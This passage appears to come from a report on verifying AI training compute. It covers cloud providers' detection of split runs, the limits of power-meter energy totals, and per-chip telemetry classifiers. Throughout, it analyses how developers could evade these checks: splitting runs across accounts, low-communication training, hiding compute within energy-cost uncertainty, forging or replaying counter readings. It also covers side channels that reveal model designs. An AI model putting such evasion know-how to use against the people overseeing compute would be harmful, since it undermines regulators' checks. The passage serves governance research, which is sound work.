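The second assumption is the safest, since providers already collect most of these readings. Identity checks are less complete. Heim and colleagues noted that Biden's order would have made providers verify only foreign customers, and proposed extending the checks to the domestic customers who use the most compute. Sharing is the most politically difficult. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would require coordination between the United States, the EU and China, though they think providers might start voluntarily.

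For the fifth assumption, they take 18 months as the longest a developer would want to spend on training, and about 100 days as typical. If a developer can avoid detection only by taking three years or more, they call the result "effectively safe", because by then the best models will have improved and society will have had time to react. That standard is sensible for safety policy but not enough to enforce the law, since a model that reaches 10^26 FLOP after four years is still over the threshold.

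### Sorting individual jobs

The first step classifies each job as "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider checks the job's total computation, its rate (the total divided by the duration) and the bandwidth between machines (how fast they can exchange data) against a cut-off for each. A job that reaches all three cut-offs counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potentially training.

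For the total, Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the US threshold. A cut-off of 10^26 would be useless because a developer could split a run into pieces that each stay below it. With a cut-off of 10^24, the developer would have to split a 10^26 FLOP run into more than 100 pieces to do this. The example cluster does 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

Some invented jobs on the example cluster's chips show how the sorting works. They use a rate cut-off of about 10^18 operations per second.

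| Job | Total (FLOP) | Rate (FLOP per second) | Links between machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for a day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^19 | Fast | Training |
| 2,000 chips for 30 days | 2.1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^17 | Fast | Potentially training |
| 5,000 chips for two days | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^18 | Slow | Potentially training |
| 500 chips for ten days | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^17 | Slow | Non-training |

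The third job may well be separate copies of a finished model answering users. The method deliberately leaves it under suspicion because Seferis and Fist would rather inspect unnecessarily than miss a dangerous run. A provider with detailed chip readings could narrow down the middle group.

Their argument about disguise is convincing within its limits. A developer can add fake activity to a job, but this only adds computation and traffic and can't remove the operations that training needs. If the cut-offs are low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below them, fake activity can't bring a real run under them. The argument doesn't cover training methods that need less traffic.

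### Searching every interval

The second step looks at all the jobs of one customer, including jobs submitted but not yet started. It takes every possible interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, and picks out the jobs in it that might be training. It then makes three checks:

- It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
- It adds up jobs that ran side by side, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
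- It adds up combinations of the two.

The provider marks the customer "to-be-inspected" if any combined total reaches the legal threshold of 10^26 or any combined rate reaches the rate cut-off. The cut-off for the total is now the full threshold because the total adds up the pieces of a split run.

Searching every interval is equivalent to using rolling windows of every length. Suppose a customer trains on the example cluster for 15 days in March, then stops until November and trains for another 14 days. No quarter or 90-day window comes near 10^26 FLOP, but an interval from March to November contains both jobs, which total 1.002 × 10^26 FLOP. Waiting between jobs therefore doesn't help the customer avoid detection, provided that the records go back far enough and the customer code hasn't changed.

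This requires more data than an aggregate report normally contains. The provider needs each job's start, end, total and bandwidth, and the traffic between jobs. It could keep these records private and send the regulator only a suspicious customer's code, but a run split between providers would then go unnoticed unless they pooled at least some of their records.

### Why the rate matters as well as the total

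A test on the total alone may flag a run only when it is nearly over, and it depends on an unbroken record of everything the customer has done. A test on the rate can flag a run on its first day and needs no earlier records. Splitting a run into consecutive jobs doesn't slow it down, so a developer who opens a new account every week would still exceed the rate cut-off in each one.

The cut-off follows from the time the regulator wants to force a secret run to take. To make 10^26 operations last at least three years, the regulator sets it at

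10^26 / (3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second.

Each chip in the example cluster works at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so about 2,600 chips reach this rate.

| Time to reach 10^26 | Operations per second | Example cluster's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days (typical run) | 1.2 × 10^19 | 29,000 |
| 18 months (longest expected) | 2.1 × 10^18 | 5,300 |
| 3 years | 1.06 × 10^18 | 2,600 |
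| 4 years | 7.9 × 10^17 | 2,000 |

Seferis and Fist want a cut-off that corresponds to three or four years, which would apply to many customers who have no plans to train a frontier model. If a provider divided the example cluster equally among 37 customers, each would have about 2,700 chips and need further review, although none could reach even 3% of the threshold in a month. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would lower the three-year cut-off to about 260 chips. If the provider calculates at peak speed instead of 40% utilisation, the cut-offs fall by another factor of 2.5.

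The method as written is even stricter, because any job that reaches the rate cut-off qualifies for inspection, however short it is. A customer who borrows 3,000 chips for an hour performs 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the threshold, and is still listed for inspection. A cut-off this far below frontier speed catches companies well outside the few that can finance frontier training. Seferis and Fist's argument that unnecessary inspections would be affordable because there are so few such companies therefore doesn't really support this cut-off.

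Quarterly totals would avoid the worst of this. A customer who stays below 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP every quarter, about a twelfth of the 10^26 threshold, cannot reach the threshold in three years. The regulator would need only one number per customer per quarter, and the customer with the one-hour job would be left alone. The drawback is delay, because the example cluster could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP one after another in the 90 days before a quarterly report.

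The cut-offs would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If legislators lowered the threshold at the same pace, it would be 27 times lower after three years, and the three-year rate would fall to about 100 of today's chips.

### Accounts that train in parallel

Training in parallel through several companies is a more serious problem, because it divides the rate as well as the total. Suppose a developer rents the example cluster through 50 companies with 2,000 chips each. In 29 days, each company performs 2 × 10^24 FLOP at a rate of 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Each job is large enough to count as potential training, but every company stays below the cut-offs for the rate and the combined total, and below the quarterly trigger of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

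The search adds parallel jobs together if they exchange enough data, but it examines one customer code at a time. It would find the 50 jobs if identity checks had shown that one developer was behind all the companies, but otherwise it would never compare the jobs with one another. A provider could extend the search to all its customers, but the traffic may well go to a machine at a different provider.

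The amount of traffic would depend on the training method. In data-parallel training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly combines its results with the other sites' results. Sites usually do this after every training step, which requires very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that reduce this communication, often by as much as 500 times. INTELLECT-1's developers trained it over the internet on several continents, synchronising its copies only once every 38 minutes, and they could have made the gaps longer.

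Even that leaves a trace in network traffic. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 400 gigabytes. Sending it every 38 minutes comes to about 15 terabytes a day, or an average of 1.4 gigabits per second. This is far below the 300 gigabits per second in the Commerce Department's definition of a cluster, but it is still a lot of data, and Seferis and Fist point out that a normal training job has little reason to send anything to the outside world. They would set the limit on data exchange a few orders of magnitude below what ordinary training needs. The exact limit matters because a method that cuts data exchange by a factor of 500 would stay under a limit 100 times lower but exceed one 1,000 times lower.

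They also expect the regular timing of the exchanges to reveal a split run. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, since a developer could vary the timing. They think providers might detect parallel training from traffic volumes and network addresses, but that this would be difficult unless the providers shared information.

Seferis and Fist say their method fails outright in one case, when training needs almost no communication. Some models pass each token through only some of several alternative parts of the network, called "experts". If a developer could train the experts separately and join them at the end, the training would produce hardly any traffic to detect. Researchers have tried this on small models. Experiments with infrequent synchronisation were also small when Seferis and Fist assessed them, with up to a billion parameters and four servers of eight chips. Kryś and colleagues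 report later models of around 10 billion parameters, which did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Large companies have already trained frontier models such as GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but openly and over their own connections.

In 2026 Ansari still considered it unclear whether low-communication training could keep up with the frontier, but warned that if it did, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. What a provider could detect today is also uncertain, because Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through each tactic and report no trial on real cloud records. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. So nobody knows how many ordinary customers the method would flag, or how often two unrelated jobs exchange as much data as two halves of a hidden run.

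## Energy totals: how much computation a power meter can rule out

Seferis and Fist's search for split runs uses cloud providers' own records, so the regulator has to trust the provider. An electricity meter would give the regulator an independent source, because its readings would not pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. Inspectors could clamp the meter around the cable that supplies a data centre and seal it against tampering. Computing uses energy, so the total for a month should put an upper limit on how much computation the chips did.

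*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the number of operations by multiplying the metered energy by the operations a chip performs per unit of energy. It warns that this ratio varies with the workload, and considers the method best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a cruder method, in which the regulator compares a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. A large excess would suggest undeclared chips.

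*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide by declaring some work, secretly doing more, and arranging everything behind the meter so that the energy total is still consistent with the declared work. Its measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy total cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at peak speed in the same period. If β is 0.1, the operator could be hiding up to a tenth of the machine's peak capacity.

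### The energy cost of an operation

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P0

P is the power in watts (joules per second), F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses. P0 is the overhead, which the equipment draws whether or not it is computing, for example through leakage current and cooling. The value of r depends on how many transistors switch during an operation, and it rises with the square of the supply voltage. A regulator therefore cannot work out the computation by subtracting the overhead and dividing by a fixed r.

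Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies by running matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI training, on an Nvidia A100. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. The size of the matrices determines the exact number of operations, so dividing the measured energy by that number gives the energy used per operation.

| What changed | Highest cost divided by lowest |
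|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where the chip kept the data | 1.04 |

The values matter because a multiplier fed only zeros switches few transistors, while one fed constantly changing numbers switches many. Memory location made little difference here, but it would probably matter more for work that fetches more data per operation.

Other measurements support the finding that power draw depends on the values being processed. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022) ran the same multiplication on an A100 with fixed and with random numbers. With random numbers, the GPU drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), so it used about 1.7 times the energy per operation. On the newer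 H100 and H200, which can draw up to 700 watts, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports differences of up to 100 watts between kinds of data.

A busy A100 could therefore perform anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour. If the regulator knows that the chip used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18. That is enough to roughly estimate an honest operator's compute, but a dishonest operator can exploit the remaining factor of two.

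### The energy limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the regulator can trust the meter and that the declared work ran. A meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so the regulator would need another check, such as re-running part of the work. If the operator declared work that never ran, it could use the energy allowed for that work to run hidden work.

With both assumptions in place, the total energy E over the reporting window has three parts:

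E = (d × D) + (x × X) + O

D is the number of declared operations and X is the number of hidden ones. Their average energies per operation are d and x, and O is the overhead energy. The regulator knows E and D but only a range for each of d, x and O, and the operator controls where in those ranges the true values lie.

An honest operator might have had the highest plausible costs, d_max and O_max. The regulator can therefore object only if

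E > (d_max × D) + O_max

A low total raises no suspicion, since hidden work can only add energy. Suppose the declared work actually ran at the lowest cost, d_min, with the lowest overhead, O_min. The operator can then spend the difference on hidden operations without exceeding the limit. Each hidden operation costs at least x_min, so the largest possible number is

X_max = [(d_max − d_min) × D + (O_max − O_min)] / x_min

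To turn this into a share of the machine's capacity, divide by M, the number of operations the machine could do in the window at peak speed in the declared number format. Writing h for D / M, the share of capacity that the declared work uses, gives

β_energy = h × (d_max − d_min) / x_min + (O_max − O_min) / (x_min × M)

The first term grows with h. Every declared operation has an uncertain cost, so a busier machine provides more cover.

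### The limit set by free machine time

Hidden operations also have to fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the window, which leaves 1 − h. How much the operator can do in that time depends on the number format. An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Writing γ (gamma) for the peak speed in the hidden format divided by the peak speed in the declared one, the limit is

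β_time = (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of β_energy and β_time. Declared work that fully occupies a machine leaves no time for hidden work, even though the uncertainty in the machine's energy use is large. A nearly idle machine has time for hidden work, but its energy total allows little of it. Since the operator chooses h, the regulator can rely only on the worst case, which occurs where the two limits are equal.

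### Results on the A100

The main result assumes that the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and that the regulator has confirmed the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Energy use is given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Quantity | Measured or published value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a declared operation, d | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Lowest cost of a hidden operation, x_min | 0.51 picojoules |
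| Overhead power | 59.8 to 101.0 watts |
| Speed ratio, γ | 2 |

To estimate the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings from a chip with no declared work running, in states from cold to just after a heavy calculation, and widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error. To estimate x_min, they added increasing amounts of extra work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the energy a hidden operation adds, because the total includes overhead that a switched-on chip draws anyway.

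The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. In one second, the chip then performs 1.31 × 10^14 declared operations, which alone could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules. That leaves 143 joules of uncertainty, and the overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 joules could power 3.6 × 10^14 hidden operations. The remaining 58% of the second is just long enough for the chip to perform that many 8-bit operations. Dividing by the 16-bit peak gives β = 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out a hidden workload with 16% more operations than the chip could perform if it spent the whole second on 16-bit arithmetic.

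The calculation combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the least energy-intensive hidden work and the lowest overhead, and perhaps no real workload can achieve all three. It also uses published peak speeds; with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues actually reached, β falls to 0.91. They therefore tested real schedules on an A100 and found one that hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity while its energy total was still consistent with an honest report. So the regulator cannot put β below 0.41 with this information, even if the formula's estimate is much too high.

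A figure of 0.41 is a concern for energy totals because it slightly exceeds the 40% of peak speed that the example cluster achieves in normal training. However, the test doesn't show that an operator could hide useful training on the same scale, because its hidden operations each used far less energy than those of the real model layers that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

The figure of 1.16 could also be too low. The computing centre did not let the researchers set the chip's clock speed, which is linked to its voltage. They estimate from general knowledge of chips that voltage could change the energy an operation uses by a factor of about 1.5, but they did not include this in the 1.16. An operator who can adjust the clock might be able to hide more computation.

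### What the regulator would need to know

Each further piece of information narrows one of the ranges in the formula. Each row of the table also includes the information from the rows above it. The last column shows how long the example cluster would take to perform 10^25 hidden operations if the A100 results applied to it.

| What the regulator knows or assumes | β | Time to hide 10^25 operations |
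|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 24 hours |
| Clock speed, memory use and measured cost of the declared work | 0.34 | 3.4 days |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as real model layers | 0.071 | 16 days |
| The chip was never cold during the window | 0.059 | 20 days |

The largest reduction in β, from 1.16 to 0.34, comes from re-running the declared work on the regulator's own hardware and measuring the energy it uses. The regulator no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty remains because two chips never use exactly the same energy. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2% to 3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules. If the regulator's chips came from a different manufacturer, the gap might be 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β to about 0.54.

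Re-running helps only if the regulator also knows the clock speed the operator used. Otherwise, the voltage is uncertain and β stays at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is ready for use, so a regulator could not reach 0.34 today.

The limit on hidden computation falls further if we assume that the hidden work is useful. The floor of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, processing real text in 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules, depending on the configuration. With a floor of 2.53, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, the same spare energy is enough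 for only a fifth as many operations.

This assumption is reasonable if the regulator is worried about training, but two configurations of one layer cannot establish a minimum for all useful work. The assumption also helps a good deal without any re-running. Using 2.53 picojoules in the formula, with the other values in the first row unchanged, gives a β of about 0.40.

The final step narrows the overhead range by leaving out readings from cold chips that had not yet loaded a program, because a chip that is busy throughout the window cannot be in that state. The lowest reading, 62.9 watts, was one of these. Leaving them out reduces the width of the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining β of 0.059, and a trusted direct measurement of overhead would reduce β to 0.030.

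Kimpson and colleagues also consider a regulator who can assume that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers are unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. Hidden operations then use more energy and run no faster than declared ones, and β falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without any re-running. The argument is weaker for newer chips that support 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the A100 lacks.

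### The example cluster under the strictest conditions

At peak speed, the example cluster's 100,000 chips would perform 10^20 operations per second, or 3.15 × 10^27 a year. Multiplying by 0.059 gives the amount that an energy total could not exclude:

0.059 × 3.15 × 10^27 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year.

That is almost twice the US state threshold and 19 times the EU's. The operator could reach 10^25 hidden operations in about 20 days and 10^26 in about 196 days. The cluster normally runs at 40% of its peak, so the hidden work would equal about 15% of its ordinary output. That is roughly twice the 7.9% a regulator could tolerate when ruling out a run of 10^26 operations over a year.

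These figures are extrapolated from one model of GPU to a hypothetical cluster with faster chips. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole data centre, where the operator can also choose how to spread declared work across thousands of chips. They read the energy from a counter inside the chip, whereas an external meter would also record power-conversion losses and cooling energy, which would add to the uncertain overhead. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters can cover a whole site, but metering each chip precisely might require changes to the servers.

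The formula counts hardware operations, which can exceed reportable training FLOP. Repeated forward passes, which the EU rule excludes, can add a third to the hardware count, so 10^25 hidden operations might include only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reportable training. Some of the hidden operations might not be training at all.

Energy totals work better when the operator claims to have done no computation. If h is zero, only the overhead is uncertain, and β is 0.26 even if the hidden operations use as little energy as possible. In the earlier example, the operator falsely claims three days of maintenance. If the A100 figures apply there, the operator could hide at most 6.7 × 10^24 operations from an energy total for those days, so the meter would expose the run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

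### Random error and uncertainty the operator controls

Kimpson and colleagues leave meter noise out of β because random errors average away over a long window, as long as they are centred on zero and each error is related only to others close to it in time. Readings that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. If the errors are independent, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of readings.

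A dishonest operator can run the declared work using little energy in every second of the year. The effects don't cancel out, so the total hidden computation grows in proportion to time. To compare this with the effect of random meter error, suppose a meter on the example cluster takes one reading per second, each with a random error equivalent to 5% of the cluster's normal output, or 2 × 10^18 operations.

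| Window | Typical random error (operations) | Hidden work at β = 0.059 (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^18 |
| 1 day | 5.9 × 10^20 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 30 days | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

Over a single second, the random error and the possible hidden work are of similar size. After a year, the random error is about a thousandth of the EU threshold, while the possible hidden work is 19 times the threshold. Using a more precise meter or watching for longer reduces only the random error, which is already negligible.

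If a meter always reads 1% too low, its error also grows in proportion to time, because every reading is wrong in the same direction. But the operator doesn't control this error, and the regulator can test the meter against a reference and correct the readings.

Shorter reporting windows don't solve the problem either. With 15-day energy totals, an operator could hide only 7.6 × 10^24 operations per window, which is below the EU threshold, but it could continue the same run in the next window. The regulator would therefore have to add up the possible hidden work from every window, and the yearly total would still be 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

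### What faster readings can add

If the energy used per unit of computation and the overhead can vary freely within their ranges, a regulator can learn no more about the amount of computation from a second-by-second power record than from the total energy. Real chips are more constrained, for example because they can change their power only so fast. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a regulator who modelled such constraints could narrow β somewhat.

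Faster readings are more useful for telling what kind of work is running. During large training runs, chips typically alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw and searched five-minute recordings for this rhythm. With at least two readings per second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, and wrongly flagged 1% of recordings without a large training run.

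Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because each reading then blended the high-power and low-power phases. A monthly energy total completely removes the alternation between them. Evidence from real hardware is still limited to single chips. For example, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a very fast current probe on an H200 to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy.

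Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector, and a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. Detecting a training run doesn't show how large it is. If the operator is allowed to train models below the threshold, the regulator will need another way to tell a permitted run from one that is too large, and the energy total is a poor way to do that.

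## Chip-level readings: what one measurement per second adds

A meter on the supply cable gives one reading for everything in the data centre. Each AI chip also has its own sensors, which software can read without slowing the chip. With one reading per second from every chip, a regulator could estimate how many chip-hours went into training, which it couldn't do from an energy total. But a competitor with the same readings could learn a good deal about the developer's models.

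### Recognising training from nine counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well such readings identify training. It used nine counters available on all recent Nvidia GPUs through the company's standard management software. They measure the chip's utilisation, its memory's utilisation, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. None counts operations, so a regulator would still need to assume a computing speed to convert chip-hours into FLOP.

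The data consist of one reading per second from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. In 867 runs the chips trained a model, and nearly half of these runs were disguised. In another 352 the chips ran a finished model, for example to answer queries. The remaining 185 covered other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, as well as idle chips.

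Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how much it fluctuated. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. They tested it only on runs that were not in its training data.

The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, 98.15%. The 3.06% is a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and as recently as April 2026 Ansari knew of no published rate of this kind.

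A regulator will sometimes have to classify readings from a chip model that its classifier was not trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99% every time. When they trained it on only one model, accuracy stayed above 90% if both the training and test chips were data-centre chips, but often fell below 50% if it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre one. A regulator can avoid this by training on readings from many kinds of chip. But all nine models came from Nvidia and no machine had more than eight GPUs, so nobody knows how well the method would work on Google's or Huawei's chips, or on a run across the whole example cluster. Disguise also lowers detection, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest kinds if the classifier was not trained on them.

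### Whether the readings are genuine

All of these results depend on the regulator being able to trust the readings. Trusting them is fairly reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, who don't control the host machine. But a developer with its own chips controls the software that reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it could invent readings, or replay a recording of permitted work while the chip did something else. Improving the classifier would not reveal either deception.

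Current chips offer little protection against tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The paper examines an alternative that needs no trusted counters, in which the regulator sends the chip puzzles and times the answers. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else, but doesn't show what.

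Rahman and Tajdari set out what a trustworthy system would need:

- a way to read the counters that the operator cannot alter;
- a signature on every reading, with protection against replaying old ones;
- proof that the machine is running the approved classifier.

An outside power meter could expose some forgeries. In a test on one desktop computer during ordinary work, wall power measured by a smart plug rose by 0.97 watts for every watt that the GPU reported. Some disguised runs also made the computer's main processor work hard, which showed up in the plug's readings but not in the GPU's counters. An operator who forged the GPU's readings would also have to keep them consistent with the meter.

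### What an average would remove

Rahman and Tajdari recommend a two-stage version of the classifier. The first stage separates AI from other computing, relying heavily on levels such as average power and peak memory use. The second stage separates training from running a finished model. It leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, partly because they differ between chips and partly because an operator could imitate them. The second stage therefore depends mostly on how the readings change over time, and a long average hides those changes.

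| Feature | In an hourly average for one chip |
|---|---|
| Average power, memory use, temperature and clock speed | Survives |
| Power relative to utilisation | Survives approximately |
| Share of time spent idle | Survives only as lower utilisation |
| Size of the fluctuations | Lost |
| Resemblance between readings 1 to 20 seconds apart | Lost |
| Repeating cycles in power | Lost |
| Growth in memory use during the first 30 seconds | Lost |
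| Number of switches between busy and idle | Lost |

Averaging over the cluster would also mix the remaining power levels of different jobs. If half the chips drew 600 watts and half drew 200, the report would show an average of 400 watts, which might not match any chip's power draw.

Nobody appears to have measured how accurately hourly or daily averages can separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari's longest window was two minutes, and it contained 120 separate readings. They leave the lowest workable sampling rate to future research.

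Averages are probably a poor way to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran a separate test on 286 configurations of non-training work, looking only at how many operations the chip performed for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. A verifier could not have distinguished those 101 from training using an average of the ratio, however accurate.

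They are more optimistic about energy. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as running the model on them, and they argue that developers can't remove this difference by disguising the training. But a regulator who sees only a chip's hourly energy use doesn't know how many tokens it processed. A chip that trained on one million tokens and a chip that ran a finished model on three million could use about the same energy.

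In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, even one-second averages were too coarse for their facility-level detector. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier succeeds at one reading per second, presumably because it has eight other counters and can use slower patterns.

### What the readings reveal about a model

The readings can reveal a model's design, although Rahman and Tajdari call the counters privacy-preserving because the readings contain no code, weights or training data. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded only power and temperature, about seven times a second for two minutes, while a GPU ran a language model. Any user of the GPU can read both without administrator rights.

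From these recordings, a neural network identified which of four families a public model came from, with an average accuracy of 89%. Within two of the families, it also distinguished models with different numbers of layers or attention heads (parallel units that relate the words of a text to each other) without error. Its accuracy fell only slightly when other jobs ran on the same GPU. Chaudhuri and colleagues then used the layer and head counts of a small translation model to build a substitute whose output closely matched the original's.

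Their classifier had an easier task than a real competitor would, because it chose among eight public language models it had already seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could work out an entirely new design this way. The classifier also had several readings per second instead of one, although Rahman and Tajdari's system would add seven more counters.

Because of this problem, Nvidia advised turning the readings off for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs shared between customers. A regulator who wanted continuous readings from every chip would need them left on for those uses too.

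Other measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered network designs and some weights from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from a record of which experts inside a model processed each token.

Copying a complete set of weights from power readings is much harder. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Recovering an encryption key took fewer than ten recordings. Making a working copy of an 11-layer image-recognition network took 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, the attacker needed more than ten million recordings for the first layer alone.

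Attacks of this kind follow individual steps of a calculation, but one reading per second from a chip in the example cluster would cover 4 × 10^14 FLOP. The counters therefore put a model's design and the developer's business information at risk much more than the weights.

Averaging may protect developers less than they hope. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' recordings, different models drew visibly different amounts of power, and averaging preserves steady differences like these. An hourly average could therefore remove the patterns a regulator needs to recognise training and still give a competitor a clue to the model's size. On a commercial cluster, changes in demand would probably make that clue less reliable.

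### Reporting only chip-hours per class

Each machine could instead classify its own readings, delete them, and report only how many chip-hours fell into each class. The example cluster produces about 78 billion readings a day from the nine counters, and this would reduce them to three numbers. A report for a 30-day month might look like this, with the last column calculated at 40% utilisation:

| Class | Chip-hours | Computation (FLOP) |
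|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 million | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Running finished models | 48 million | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Other work | 4 million | 5.8 × 10^24 |

If the labels are correct, no model received more than 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, a much lower limit than the 1.04 × 10^26 from the cluster's total alone. Even if the chips had run at peak speed, the limit would be 7.2 × 10^25, so no model could have crossed the US threshold through this month's training alone. A model could still have crossed the EU threshold, because the report doesn't show whether the 20 million chip-hours went into one model or ten.

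The classes also differ from the legal categories, so even with a perfect classifier, the training total can be too low or too high as a measure of what the law covers. It would probably leave out chips generating private synthetic data, which counts under the EU rule, because they are running a finished model. It can also include failed experiments, which look like training but don't count.

Deleting the readings protects the developer but prevents anyone from checking the labels later. A dishonest operator could replace the classifier with one that never outputs "training", and the report would still look normal. The operator could keep the readings under seal for a few months and let inspectors recheck a random sample, but then the regime would no longer be limited to aggregates.

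Totals have one practical advantage over alarms because inspectors can subtract the expected errors from a monthly total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored a single H200 with an external current probe. During just under half an hour of ordinary text generation, a classifier raised three false alarms, or 6.3 an hour. Three alarms are too few to establish a reliable rate, but if every chip in the example cluster behaved like this, inspectors would receive 630,000 false alarms an hour.

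### A year of false positives

Suppose the example cluster trains nothing for a year and only answers users. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would label 26.8 million of the cluster's 876 million chip-hours as training:

876 million × 0.0306 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU threshold. The imaginary training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 95 days.

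When a cluster does little training, even a small error rate on its other work can make most of its training labels wrong. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where most runs were training, 97.4% of the windows labelled as training were labelled correctly. On a cluster that spent 1% of its time on training, only about a quarter of the training labels would be correct.

If the regulator knows the error rates, it can correct for them. Let p be the true share of chip-hours spent on training and m the share that the classifier labels as training. Let r be the share of real training that it recognises, here 0.989, and f the false-positive rate, here 0.0306. Then

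m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

If the cluster trained nothing, m equals f and the corrected share is zero. If it spent 0.79% of the year on a run of 10^25 FLOP, the classifier would label 3.82% of the chip-hours as training, and the formula would return 0.79%.

Knowing f precisely enough is difficult. For the example cluster, an error of 0.76 percentage points in f shifts the corrected total by 10^25 FLOP a year. Rahman and Tajdari give their overall accuracy as 98.21% plus or minus 0.84 points. If f is also uncertain by 0.84 points, the corrected total is uncertain by 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP a year, slightly more than the EU threshold. The correction would work much better for the US threshold, where the regulator could tolerate an error of 7.6 points.

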